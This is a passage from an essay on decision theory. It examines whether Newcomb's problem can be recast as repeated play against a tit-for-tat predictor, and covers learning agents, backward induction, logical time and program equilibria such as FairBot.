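5. The predictor cooperates after the player has cooperated and defects after she has defected. In effect, it plays tit for tat.
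6. Against tit for tat, a program that always cooperates earns more than one that always defects. The player should therefore pick the program that always one-boxes.
7. Rolling the loop back up, she should also one-box in the original problem.

The last step is the only one about a single choice, and the others could all be correct even if it failed.

Lewis's fellow prisoner is an unreliable predictor who plays once. In the unrolled game, the predictor plays many times and is perfectly reliable after the first round, because the player has given up the power to vary her choice. The argument's author later conceded that the unrolling was loosely explained and welcomed *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* as a better account. That essay distinguishes between two kinds of game. In the first, one player sees the other's move before choosing. In the second, two programs can each make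 their output depend on the other's. Unrolling replaces the second kind with the first.

### Is the predictor playing a prisoner's dilemma?

The player's payoffs are the same as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, so her half of the game fits the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

The predictor's payoffs do not match those of a prisoner's dilemma, because the predictor has nothing to win. One suggestion is to give it a point for each correct forecast, but the payoffs still don't match. The predictor would do better by filling the box for a one-boxer and leaving it empty for a two-boxer, whereas a prisoner does better by defecting whatever the other prisoner does. Woodward (2006) raised this difficulty in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, long before the unrolling argument appeared. Woodward agrees that one-boxing wins when Newcomb's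 problem is repeated indefinitely, but denies that the result is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the predictor has no ranking of outcomes and gains nothing from cooperation. Woodward can infer at most that the predictor wants the chooser to get something but not everything.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, describes versions in which the predictor also has preferences about the outcome. In these versions, it is an equilibrium for the predictor to predict two boxes and the chooser to take both, but both would prefer the outcome in which the predictor predicts one box and the chooser takes one.

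The unrolling argument does not need such a predictor. Its sixth step uses only the player's payoffs and the rule for filling the box, so a machine that copied her last choice would do just as well. A mechanical opponent even makes the argument simpler, because the set-up specifies the rule it follows. When two strategic players repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, both tit for tat and defecting in every round can be stable, so a player needs some reason to expect one rather than the other.

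### Ten rounds against tit for tat

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the first opaque box is full. A player who always one-boxes collects $1,000,000 ten times. A player who always two-boxes collects $1,001,000 in the first round and $1,000 in each of the other nine. The table adds some strategies that change their choice along the way:

| Strategy | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Always one-box | $10,000,000 |
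| Always two-box | $1,010,000 |
| Alternate, starting with two-boxing | $5,005,000 |
| One-box nine times, then two-box | $10,001,000 |
| One-box eight times, then two-box twice | $9,002,000 |

Alternating does badly because each full box that the player exploits is followed by an empty one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, taking turns gains nothing if the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least half the sum of the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. Here those two payoffs are $1,001,000 and $0, so half their sum is $500,500, well below the $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation.

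The best strategy in the table one-boxes until the last round and then takes both boxes. No later box depends on the last choice, so the player loses nothing by taking the extra $1,000. Schwarz's *Iterated prisoner dilemmas* makes the same point about a 100-round game. In each round, both players get $10 if they both cooperate and $5 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Against tit for tat, always defecting earns $510. Cooperating 99 times and then defecting earns $1,005, which is $5 more than always cooperating. The second step of the unrolling argument excludes this strategy because it requires the player's program to make the same choice every time. Always one-boxing is the better of the two fixed programs, but a player who knows which round is last can do better.

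The exception does not extend to earlier rounds. Two-boxing in the ninth round gains $1,000 and loses $1,000,000 in the tenth. In the standard argument for defecting throughout a prisoner's dilemma of known length, each player expects the other to defect in the last round whatever happens, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before. But a predictor that plays tit for tat doesn't look ahead, so it will still fill the opaque box in the last round if the player one-boxed in the round before.

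Schwarz also objects to calling such games repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In a true prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better in terms of everything the player cares about, so she should defect in every round. If cooperating is ever her best choice, the money paid in that round cannot be all she cares about. By this definition, the unrolled game is not a series of true prisoner's dilemmas even for the player, because she wants the largest total. The point is about terminology, but it shows that the dominance argument goes wrong by using a table for one round, which leaves out the next box.

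### How much must the next round count?

The player may care less about the next round than about this one. Let d be the value she places now on a dollar in the next round, so that d = 1 means the two rounds count equally. If she two-boxes, she gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round. The loss goes no further, because the box after that depends on what she does next. One-boxing is therefore better when

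d × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means that d must exceed 0.001.

The result is the same in a game without a fixed end. If the opaque box is full in the first round, always one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 / (1 − d), and always two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 + $1,000 / (1 − d). When d is 0.5, these totals are $2,000,000 and $1,002,000. When d is 0.001, both are about $1,001,001.

The discount can also stand for doubt about whether there will be another round. A player who gives future money full weight, but thinks the game has a 1% chance of continuing, has d = 0.01. She should still one-box, because a 1% chance of $1,000,000 is worth $10,000.

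The predictor may also misread or misremember the last choice. If it responds correctly with probability a, the condition becomes

d × (2a − 1) × $1,000,000 > $1,000.

When d is 0.9, a must exceed only about 0.5006. This supports Woodward's remark that the predictor needs to be only a little better than chance, provided that its forecasts depend on the player's earlier choices.

### Why CDT agrees

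A causal decision theorist cannot affect the box in front of her. She gives it some probability p of being full, as in the original problem, and she notes that two-boxing would bring her an extra $1,000 now. But she can affect the next box. Leaving out later gains that don't depend on her present choice, she values the two acts as follows:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + d × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

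She one-boxes whenever d is above 0.001, whatever the value of p. This is consistent with Nozick's rule that dominance applies only when acts do not influence the states, because her act influences whether the next box is full.

The player can justify one-boxing without subjunctive dependence, counterpossibles or a policy formed before she knew anything. EDT and FDT also recommend one-boxing here, for the same reason, and Schmidt-Petri's *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* likewise recommends it when the problem repeats indefinitely. The theories agree because the predictor now responds to a choice the player has already made instead of forecasting a future one.

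### When repetition is not enough

If the predictor keeps no record of past choices, and the player's choices don't change what it finds when it next examines her, repeating the game does not change CDT's advice. Suppose the predictor examines her before each of ten rounds and predicts her choice with 99% accuracy. She then faces ten ordinary Newcomb problems. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes every time and can expect $110,000 in total, while a one-boxer can expect $9,900,000. If the causal decision theorist's choices gradually changed her habits, and the predictor could detect those habits, she would again have a causal reason to one-box.

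So far the player has known how the predictor works. A player who starts out ignorant has to learn from her winnings. Computer scientists study such players in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different acts, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each, and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. What the program learns depends on what the predictor reads:

| The predictor responds to | A causal decision theorist who knows the set-up | A program that learns the value of each act |
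|---|---|---|
| The player's last act | One-boxes if d > 0.001 | One-boxes if it remembers its last act and has d > 0.001 |
| A forecast of her present act | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| The probabilities in her present policy | Two-boxes | Two-boxes if it keeps experimenting |

In the middle row, the program earns an average of about $990,000 in rounds where it one-boxes and about $11,000 in rounds where it two-boxes. It therefore learns to one-box, and some researchers argue that virtually any reasonable learning algorithm would do the same. Such programs treat their acts as free inputs to a causal process, much as CDT does, but the averages they learn are EDT's expected payoffs. The program cannot distinguish a causal effect from a correlation that holds every time it acts, and it earns more as a result.

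The result does not extend to everything FDT recommends. In a repeated counterfactual mugging, the program loses $100 whenever it pays, and it receives the $10,000 in other rounds, when the coin lands heads. Paying therefore looks like a pure loss, so the program learns to refuse.

The first row holds only if the program can connect an act with a reward one round later. A program that credits each reward only to the act it has just performed learns to two-box, even against tit for tat. The empty box that results from two-boxing arrives in the next round, so it counts against whatever the program does then.

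### Predictors that read a policy

An early mathematical study of the last row, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), reaches a less encouraging result for one-boxers. It covers problems in which the reward depends on the program's policy as well as on its act. Here a policy can assign probabilities to acts, so a program might one-box 90% of the time. The predictor knows these probabilities but not which act the program will draw in a given round.

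In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability q, where q is the probability that the policy assigns to one-boxing. The average rewards are:

- One-boxing: 10q
- Two-boxing: 10q + 5
- The policy as a whole: q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10, twice what always two-boxing earns. But two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing at every value of q. If the program one-boxes 90% of the time, it gets 9 on average when it one-boxes and 14 when it two-boxes. It responds by two-boxing more often, which lowers q and makes both acts worth less, and it continues until it always two-boxes and earns 5.

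Bell and colleagues prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. If a program of this kind keeps trying every act, learns accurate values and eventually settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other act would earn more while the program follows it. The only ratifiable policy here is to always two-box. A program that stops trying every act could settle on one-boxing, but only because it would never learn that two-boxing pays more.

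The difference from the middle row of the table is what the program finds when it tries two-boxing. It usually finds an empty box if the predictor forecasts the act, but a full one if the predictor reads only the policy and the program two-boxes only occasionally. The tickle defence of EDT relied on the same pattern.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the act, and that ordinary learning methods can represent such a case. They think their version is more realistic for AI systems, because someone who has a system's source code may know the probabilities of its actions without being able to foresee a random draw. In their example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers would not know which to expect, and careful driving might look best. But once many careful cars were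 on the road and other drivers had learned that these cars were timid, people would cut in front of them more often, a problem the daily experiment would not have revealed.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In a version of the Death in Damascus problem, Death knows the probabilities with which a traveller chooses between Aleppo and Damascus. The traveller gets 10 if she escapes, 5 if Death finds her in Aleppo and 0 if he finds her in Damascus. Going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 is the only ratifiable policy and also the best. Bell and colleagues found that simulated learners reliably reached it if they reduced their experimenting slowly enough. Newcomb's problem is difficult for these learners because the best policy is always to one-box, but two-boxing looks better to anyone following that policy.

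Researchers have since observed a similar pressure in a large language model, Kimi K2.6. They trained it on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, the case in which Lewis's equivalence is clearest. Each copy got one point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it gained two points and the other lost one. The researchers scored each attempt against others in its group and reinforced those that beat the group's average. In any mixed group, the defectors did better than the cooperators, although a group of cooperators would have done better than a group of defectors.

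After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, across 1,000 samples. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. The experiment shows that repeated play with a copy can make a model more sympathetic to two-boxing, even though mutual cooperation would have earned more. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect cheaply, so the experiment does not show how strong the effect would be when commercial models are trained.

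### Learning the value of whole policies

A program can avoid this trap by comparing policies instead of acts. If it followed each policy long enough to measure the policy's average reward, it would find that always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that programs that assign values directly to policies usually settle on the best policy they consider.

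Infra-Bayesianism also has an agent compare policies. It is a theory of decision and learning under uncertainty for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Where the agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities, she considers a set of possibilities and judges each policy by the worst of them. One of the theory's proponents claims that such agents can learn to earn what FDT would earn in many repeated Newcomb-like problems, provided the outcome does not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. The transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor breaks this condition. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing a full one never sees a full one, so she cannot learn what her policy costs her.

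In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a simple program of this kind on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The program chose from a list of policies, each with a probability q of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy a read the chosen policy and forecast one-boxing with probability

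q × (2a − 1) + (1 − a).

At a = 1, this equals q, as in Bell and colleagues' version. At a = 0.5, it is always 0.5, so the policy makes no difference. The expected reward is

$10 × [q × (2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + $1 × (1 − q).

Raising q increases the reward when 10 × (2a − 1) > 1, that is, when a exceeds 0.55. With a at 0.9, for example, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program consistently one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below.

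The 1,000 episodes are repeated trials, but the program did not learn from them. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they say there was nothing left to learn. The test therefore confirms that the program calculates correctly, not that it would discover one-boxing from experience. Because the set-up was fully known, the rule about worst cases also seems to have had no effect.

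Aryal and colleagues write that the program one-boxes "for the correct reason", unlike a follower of EDT. But in their simulation, the program's choice of policy causes the forecast, because the program passes its policy to the environment, which uses it to determine the forecast. A causal decision theorist who could choose her policy at that stage would also choose to one-box, just as she would hire a guard before the predictor examined her.

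## Does the answer for the repeated game carry over to a single choice?

CDT recommends one-boxing against a predictor that copies the player's last choice, because today's choice determines what will be in tomorrow's box. The last step of the unrolling argument extends this recommendation to someone who will choose only once. She has no later box to influence, so she needs a different reason to one-box. The philosopher Christoph Schmidt-Petri also compared Newcomb's problem with repeated play but concluded that a person who chooses once should take both boxes.

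### Two boxes once, one box indefinitely

Schmidt-Petri's *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (first presented in 2001, published in 2005) starts from Lewis's claim that Newcomb's problem has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, with one-boxing as cooperation. According to game theory, players should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma but can do better by cooperating if the game repeats indefinitely. He concludes that the chooser should take both boxes if she plays once, and one box if she keeps playing with no fixed end. On this view, causal decision theorists are right about the single choice, and the one-boxers' answer is right only for the repeated game.

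Schmidt-Petri also explains the predictor's success without assuming it has extraordinary powers. The players in a prisoner's dilemma have symmetric payoffs, so if each wants only to maximise her own winnings, they will behave alike. In a single game both defect, which means the chooser takes both boxes and the predictor has forecast that she will. Hofstadter also expected rational players to act alike, but he wanted each player to use that fact when choosing, which leads her to cooperate. Schmidt-Petri treats the match only as a result of each player separately doing what is best for her.

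Woodward objected that this explanation gives the predictor a prisoner's payoffs, although Newcomb's predictor has nothing to win. The explanation also covers only people who all choose the same way. Neal points out that if every participant were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice, and predicting it would be trivial. A proper Newcomb predictor has to distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers, and much of its skill must lie in working out how each person will decide, rationally or not. These objections don't weaken Schmidt-Petri's case for two-boxing in a single round, because the dominance argument uses only the chooser's payoffs.

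### Does Nozick describe one round or several?

Schmidt-Petri thinks one-boxing and two-boxing both seem plausible partly because Nozick's description fits either a single game or a repeated one. In the 1969 essay, the predictor has often been right about the chooser's past choices and about other people's choices in this situation. A reader could easily picture someone who has faced this choice before and will face it again.

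The ambiguity is real, but it cannot explain much of the disagreement. When Nozick restated the problem for Gardner's column, he wrote that the predictor had been right about the chooser in other situations, which suggests that she is new to this one. Even if she had faced the boxes before, only a later round could give her a causal reason to one-box now, and Nozick mentions none. Misreading is also unlikely to explain why 21% of decision theorists favoured one-boxing in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, since they presumably know that the problem concerns a single choice.

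Neal's conditions remove the ambiguity, because the chooser cares only about the money from one episode and has no wish to help another participant or protect the predictor's wealth. Neal adds that this probably means nobody may take part twice. He notes that the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 and thought it contrary to the spirit of the problem. Neal makes similar assumptions about the prisoner's dilemma, where the players are certain that they will never face the situation again, that neither can retaliate, and that their reputations will not suffer in any way they care about.

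Neal excludes the unrolling argument's best reason for one-boxing by stipulation. Its supporters could object, but the exclusion keeps the problem useful for choosing between CDT and EDT. If one-boxing has a large enough causal benefit, both theories recommend it.

The argument for one-boxing in the repeated game also depends on the same person giving up the $1,000 and collecting the $1,000,000. Suppose ten strangers stand in a queue and each chooses once. The first opaque box is full, and the predictor fills each later one if the person ahead one-boxed. Ten one-boxers would collect $10,000,000 in total and ten two-boxers $1,010,000, the same as one player would over ten rounds. But a stranger who cares only about her own money takes both boxes, because the million that her one-boxing would produce goes to the next person in the queue. She has a causal reason to one-box only if she values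 a dollar in that person's hands at more than a tenth of a cent in her own.

### Why ten rounds cannot be divided by ten

The fact that one-boxing is best over ten rounds does not show that it is best in each of them, or in one round on its own. Schwarz explains that people often treat the money from each round as though it were everything the player wanted from that round, and then add up the rounds, but preferences over a sequence do not generally break down into preferences over its parts. For example, whether someone prefers wine to water may depend on what else she is having. Money is simpler, since a player may always prefer more of it, but one-boxing in the fourth round still brings her $1,000 less in that round, and the gain comes in the fifth round.

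Over n rounds against tit for tat, starting with a full box, a program that always one-boxes earns n × $1,000,000, and a program that always two-boxes earns $1,000,000 + n × $1,000. One-boxing earns more over two rounds ($2,000,000 against $1,002,000), but two-boxing earns more in a single round ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000), even if the player must use a program that always makes the same choice.

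EDT and FDT agree with CDT about this one-round game. The predictor has no earlier choice to copy, so the contents of the box don't depend on the player's choice in any sense. They also agree about the last of ten rounds. A player who remembers one-boxing in the ninth round knows that the tenth box is full, so taking both boxes is no evidence that it is empty. An FDT agent can treat her output for the tenth round as separate from her output for the ninth, which the predictor used. On all three theories, the best plan is to one-box nine times and then take both boxes, which earns $10,001,000.

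In the original problem, by contrast, EDT and FDT disagree with CDT because the forecast concerns the choice the agent is about to make. Unrolling removes that connection, so good advice for the unrolled game is not necessarily good advice for a game that keeps it.

### Working backwards from a known last round

A known last round can also affect earlier ones. Suppose two strategic players know that they will play ten prisoner's dilemmas. Both expect defection in the tenth, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. *How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?* describes the process as a succession of strategies. Once tit for tat is common, a player does better with a version that defects in the last round. Once that version is common, one that defects in the last two rounds does better, and cooperation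 disappears round by round, starting from the last.

If the predictor merely copies the player's last choice, a causal decision theorist has a reason to one-box in every round before the tenth. She loses that reason if the predictor also has perfect foresight and fills a box only if the player one-boxed in the previous round and will one-box in this one. (In the first round, only the forecast counts.) She will two-box in the tenth round, since no later box depends on it. The tenth box will therefore be empty whatever she does in the ninth, so she has no reason to one-box in the ninth or, by the same argument, in any earlier round.

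| The predictor fills the box if the player | CDT earns | Always one-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxed in the previous round | $10,001,000 | $10,000,000 |
| One-boxed in the previous round and will one-box in this one | $10,000 | $10,000,000 |

The causal case for one-boxing is strong against tit for tat because tit for tat cannot foresee the coming choice. The same reasoning fails against a predictor that can foresee it, as Newcomb's can.

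Philosophers disagree about whether backward induction works even for two ideal players. In *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993), Sobel discusses critics who ask whether the players would still expect defection after cooperating up to that point. A player who unexpectedly sees the other cooperate in the first round might stop believing that the other is rational, and then she would have no firm view about the tenth round. Sobel answers that these critics assume only that the players are in fact rational and well informed. He restores the argument by also assuming that they would still be rational and well informed if play had gone differently. He stresses that the argument has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

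Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden raised the related objection that players have no right to assume they will still believe in one another's rationality in later rounds. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* reconstructs the argument with a weaker assumption. Players need not believe they will be rational in later rounds, as long as they don't believe they will be irrational. Someone who has made a decision may presume she will carry it out unless she finds a reason to think otherwise.

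Real players don't seem to reason by backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction suggests. But the dispute over backward induction is about the earlier rounds. It gives a player who wants only money no reason to cooperate in a round she knows is the last, and the chooser in Newcomb's problem knows that her only round is the last.

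### When nobody knows which round is last

Backward induction starts from a known last round, so it can't be applied to a game with no known end. If the player cares enough about the next box, she will one-box even in the last round, because she doesn't know it is the last.

Hiding the exact number of rounds from the players may not be enough to prevent backward induction. Gregory Kavka, who devised the toxin puzzle, argued that it also works if they know only an upper limit. If they are sure that the game cannot last more than 1,000 rounds, they know that they would defect in the thousandth, and they can reason back from there. This seems to threaten cooperation everywhere, since no human relationship lasts forever. But the argument works only if the players are sure that they would still believe in the limit as they approached it. A woman may be certain today that she won't live to 130,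 but if she were in good health at 129, she would have reason to doubt that limit.

Advice for the repeated game can apply to a single choice when the chooser doesn't know whether that choice will be her last. If she thinks she may meet the same predictor again, CDT can recommend one-boxing today, even if the second meeting never happens. This reason disappears once she learns that there will be no second meeting, and in Neal's version of the problem she knows that from the start.

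### What the fixed program leaves out

The unrolling argument replaces the player with a program that makes the same choice every time. For example, suppose there is one paid round, and the predictor first watches an unpaid rehearsal, then fills the opaque box if the player one-boxed in the rehearsal.

| Choice in the rehearsal | Choice in the paid round | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
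| One-boxing | Two-boxing | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | One-boxing | $0 |
| Two-boxing | Two-boxing | $1,000 |

These are the four outcomes of Newcomb's problem, with the rehearsal in place of the forecast. A program that always makes the same choice can win only $1,000,000 by one-boxing or $1,000 by two-boxing, so its owner should pick the one that one-boxes. A player who can choose differently each time one-boxes in the rehearsal, takes both boxes when the money is real, and leaves with $1,001,000. So one-boxing is the best choice here only because the restriction rules out the $1,001,000 outcome that a two-boxer is aiming for.

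The word "program" makes the restriction look more natural than it is. "One-box in the rehearsal and two-box in the paid round" and "one-box until the tenth round" are also programs that a player could fix in advance. Excluding them requires assuming that the program cannot distinguish between rounds, or that the player may not use the difference.

### What could justify the restriction?

A real commitment would justify one-boxing in a single choice. If the player binds herself to one-boxing before the predictor gathers its information, she causes the box to be filled, so CDT recommends making the commitment. But then her reason to one-box is the commitment, whether or not the game is repeated, and the chooser in the original problem need not have made one.

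People tend to act as they have before, and a predictor could rely on that, but a stable character doesn't make switching to two-boxing a mistake for those who manage it. Suppose the predictor bases its forecasts on character alone, and 95% of people with a one-boxer's character one-box. Its forecasts for these people are right 95% of the time, and the other 5% take both boxes and get $1,001,000 each.

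If the chooser's character were so rigid that she could not switch, it would be unclear how advice could help her. Mackie thought the question of what to do "idle" if her previous character determines her choice, though Neal reports that Mackie softened this view for cases where the link is less strict. Neal requires that participants be free to reconsider and reach a new conclusion. He means freedom in the everyday sense, which may be compatible with determinism, and he notes that James Joyce has explained how such freedom fits the conditions of Newcomb's problem. So a defender of the restriction could argue that the chooser's act may be free and also flow from her character, so that if she had taken both boxes, she would have had a two-boxer's character all along. A causal decision theorist will answer that if she had taken both boxes, her past would have been the same, and she would have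 acted out of character.

Some one-boxers try to do without an earlier commitment by saying that the chooser settles which program she is running only when she acts, so she selects the one-boxing program by one-boxing. This is a reasonable description of decision-making, since people often discover what they are like by making up their minds. But the predictor examined her before she chose, so her selection can count in favour of a full box only if what the predictor found depends acausally on that selection, varying with it without being caused by it.

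*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), a game-theoretic study of players who can foresee one another's choices, states this premise explicitly. One-boxers assume that the predictor was right and would also have been right if the chooser had chosen differently. Two-boxers assume that the prediction would have stayed the same. The paper treats both as rational people who start from opposite assumptions. The one-boxers' assumption holds for a program that always makes the same choice, because if it had chosen differently today, it would have chosen differently yesterday too. Anyone who accepts the restriction to such programs for a single choice has therefore already accepted the one-boxers' assumption.

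FDT offers a principled reason to accept the restriction. A predictor that models the chooser's reasoning works out what she will do in the same situation she is going to face, so the model and the chooser have the same input, and the same function must return the same output. The restriction therefore suits the original problem better than the ten-round game, where a program can take the round number as an input and give a different answer in the last round. But this reasoning assumes subjunctive dependence, which the unrolling argument was meant to do without. It also brings back the difficulty over counterpossibles, because a person whose program is already running has to suppose that it returns something it does not return, whereas a person who picks one of two programs at the start is comparing things that could both happen.

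### Objections to the unrolling

Readers of the original argument objected that the predictor has no payoffs. This objection matters less here than it does for Schmidt-Petri, because a mechanical rule can replace the predictor.

The author admitted that the unrolling step was loose, and explained that the previous choice stands in for the present one because the predictor responds to what the player did last, which is the same as what she will do next. This is true only if the player is a program that cannot vary, since a free player's last choice is only evidence about her next one.

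The unrolling also probably does not fit every kind of predictor. If the predictor simulates the chooser, there has been something much like an earlier round, because a process that reasons as she does has already faced the boxes. A predictor that reads a gene has no earlier choice to draw on, and one that uses statistics draws on choices made by other people. The statistical case is closest to the repeated game with a queue of strangers, in which a self-interested person takes both boxes.

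### Does the argument still help intuition?

Schmidt-Petri uses repetition to explain why one-boxing attracts people, but still rejects it for a single choice. If it attracts them because they picture further rounds, its attraction is not evidence about a problem with only one round. Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, also explains the attraction without justifying one-boxing. Two prisoners who could agree on an outcome would together have the power to bring it about, and Hurley thinks this collective power, rather than evidence about the other player, makes cooperation attractive. People may naturally assume that the chooser and the predictor have such a power too, but the assumption is unwarranted. It would fit better in Sobel's versions of the problem, where the predictor also has preferences. Sobel suggests that these versions might leave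 room for some kinds of cooperative reasoning.

Following Shafir and Tversky, Neal thinks that people who don't know what links their choice to the forecast fall into "quasi-magical thinking" and act as though they could influence something already settled. He attributes the discomfort with defecting in the prisoner's dilemma to a moral reaction against players who care only about themselves. These explanations lead to different predictions. Telling people firmly that the predictor keeps no records and will never see them again should make many of them switch to two boxes if they are picturing later rounds. If they are confused about hidden causes, it should make little difference until someone also explains how the predictor works.

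The unrolling argument can still help a reader who finds one-boxing bizarre. It describes a situation in which leaving the $1,000 is sensible by ordinary causal standards, against a predictor that only remembers what the player did last time. Most people we deal with can remember that too, and we seldom know for certain that we are meeting someone for the last time. In the ten-round game, a player who always one-boxes gives up $1,000 in the last round compared with the best strategy, while a player who always two-boxes gives up nearly $9,000,000 over the game. A sensible person could easily acquire the one-boxing habit and feel inclined to follow it in Newcomb's problem.

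The argument also narrows the disagreement. After working through the rounds, a two-boxer can agree that always one-boxing is the better of the two fixed programs and that she would choose it if she had to pick one before play began. But she still denies that this gives her a reason to leave the $1,000 when she is free to choose again and no later box depends on her choice.

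## Can one prediction be treated as many rounds of play?

Someone who chooses only once can't influence any later box, but a predictor that works through her reasoning has, in a sense, already seen her play. The prediction might therefore take the place of the missing rounds. One version of this idea is an informal account of how some facts depend on others. Another is an exact theory of games between computer programs that can read each other's code.

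### Logical time

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) describes "logical time", an order based on what follows from what. For example, a chess player might play out a bishop move in her head, find that she would lose, and leave the bishop where it is. Her real game depends on how the imagined one went, so it comes later in logical time. If a machine proved theorems in order of proof length, a theorem's place in the list could serve as its logical time.

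An agent facing a decision can study smaller versions of her problem, or the same problem faced by players who have had less time to think. This puts her later than those players in logical time, so she can treat their choices as earlier rounds. Demski concludes that agents who understand this can play tit for tat in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and so can cooperate.

Newcomb's predictor seems to fit this description. It studies a simpler or less reflective version of the chooser and fills the box if that version one-boxes, much as tit for tat would. A predictor that comes before the chooser has to lose some accuracy, because any method short of running her whole computation may fail. This loss hardly matters with Newcomb's prizes, because EDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 0.5005.

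Demski warns against taking logical time too seriously. It aids intuition but formally adds nothing to the idea of logical dependence, so it can't supply the account of counterpossibles that FDT lacks. Demski also points out that repeated games have a great many equilibria. By the folk theorem, almost any outcome can be stable, including one in which the players nearly always defect. So showing that a game is really a repeated one doesn't show that the players should cooperate. This matters less in Newcomb's problem, because the set-up fixes the predictor's rule.

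Defending one-boxing with logical time raises a further problem. The chooser comes after the version of her that the predictor studied, so she seems to be in the last round.

Demski discusses agents in a similar position, who use logical induction to learn to predict one another by observing similar agents in similar situations. They end up roughly in a correlated equilibrium, in which each player follows a signal, such as a traffic light, and none would gain by ignoring it. As Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, the only correlated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. Demski attributes the agents' behavior to their considering only the payoff from their one decision, which leaves them worse off even in that decision. So an agent can learn from all the earlier rounds and still defect. To cooperate, she would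 have to think of her choice as part of a pattern that the earlier rounds also follow.

### One-way and looped information

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, the 2024 essay that the unrolling argument's author later welcomed, also orders decisions by something other than clock time. In "strategic time", one decision comes after another if whoever makes it can respond to the other. Two decisions, A and B, can then be related in four ways: neither can be a response to the other, only B can be a response to A, only A can be a response to B, or each can be a response to the other. In the last case, information flows in a loop.

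In this scheme, information in the ordinary Newcomb problem flows only from the chooser to the predictor. The predictor responds to her decision by forecasting it, and she cannot see the response. She therefore moves first in strategic time, although she acts after the predictor in real time. If the predictor filled the boxes after seeing her choice, everyone would agree that she should one-box. But a causal decision theorist can accept the scheme and still take both boxes, because taking both doesn't change what the predictor examined.

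A loop forms if the chooser can also work out the forecast and respond to it. Some loops are stable. If two players copy each other, for example, both can cooperate or both can defect. Other loops have no consistent solution, as when one player copies and the other does the opposite. The essay's author expects stable loops, in which programs respond only to each other's predicted choices, to correspond closely to equilibria of repeated games. Earlier work on computer programs had made part of this correspondence exact.

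### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses the player's move. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different one. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets, at best, the payoff for mutual defection.

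The players play only once, and neither knows the other's move in advance, yet cooperation is stable. But the two programs' code must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the programs defect against each other. A predictor that filled the box only for one exact program text would also make the problem unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense.

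Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem for games played once, which shows that programs that read each other's code can sustain mutual cooperation but also many other outcomes. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players' strategies make possible, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold her to by punishing her. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. One program could then always cooperate while the other cooperated only 60% of the time, giving their owners 1.8 and 3.4 on average. Both amounts are more than 1, so the threat of defection can sustain this unequal outcome.

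### FairBot and the boxes

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted a program that could cooperate with programs written differently from it. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays another FairBot, both searches succeed, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. The proof system can show that if there is a proof that both programs cooperate, then they do cooperate. By Löb's theorem, which also produced the mistake in the five-and-ten problem, the system can therefore prove that they cooperate.

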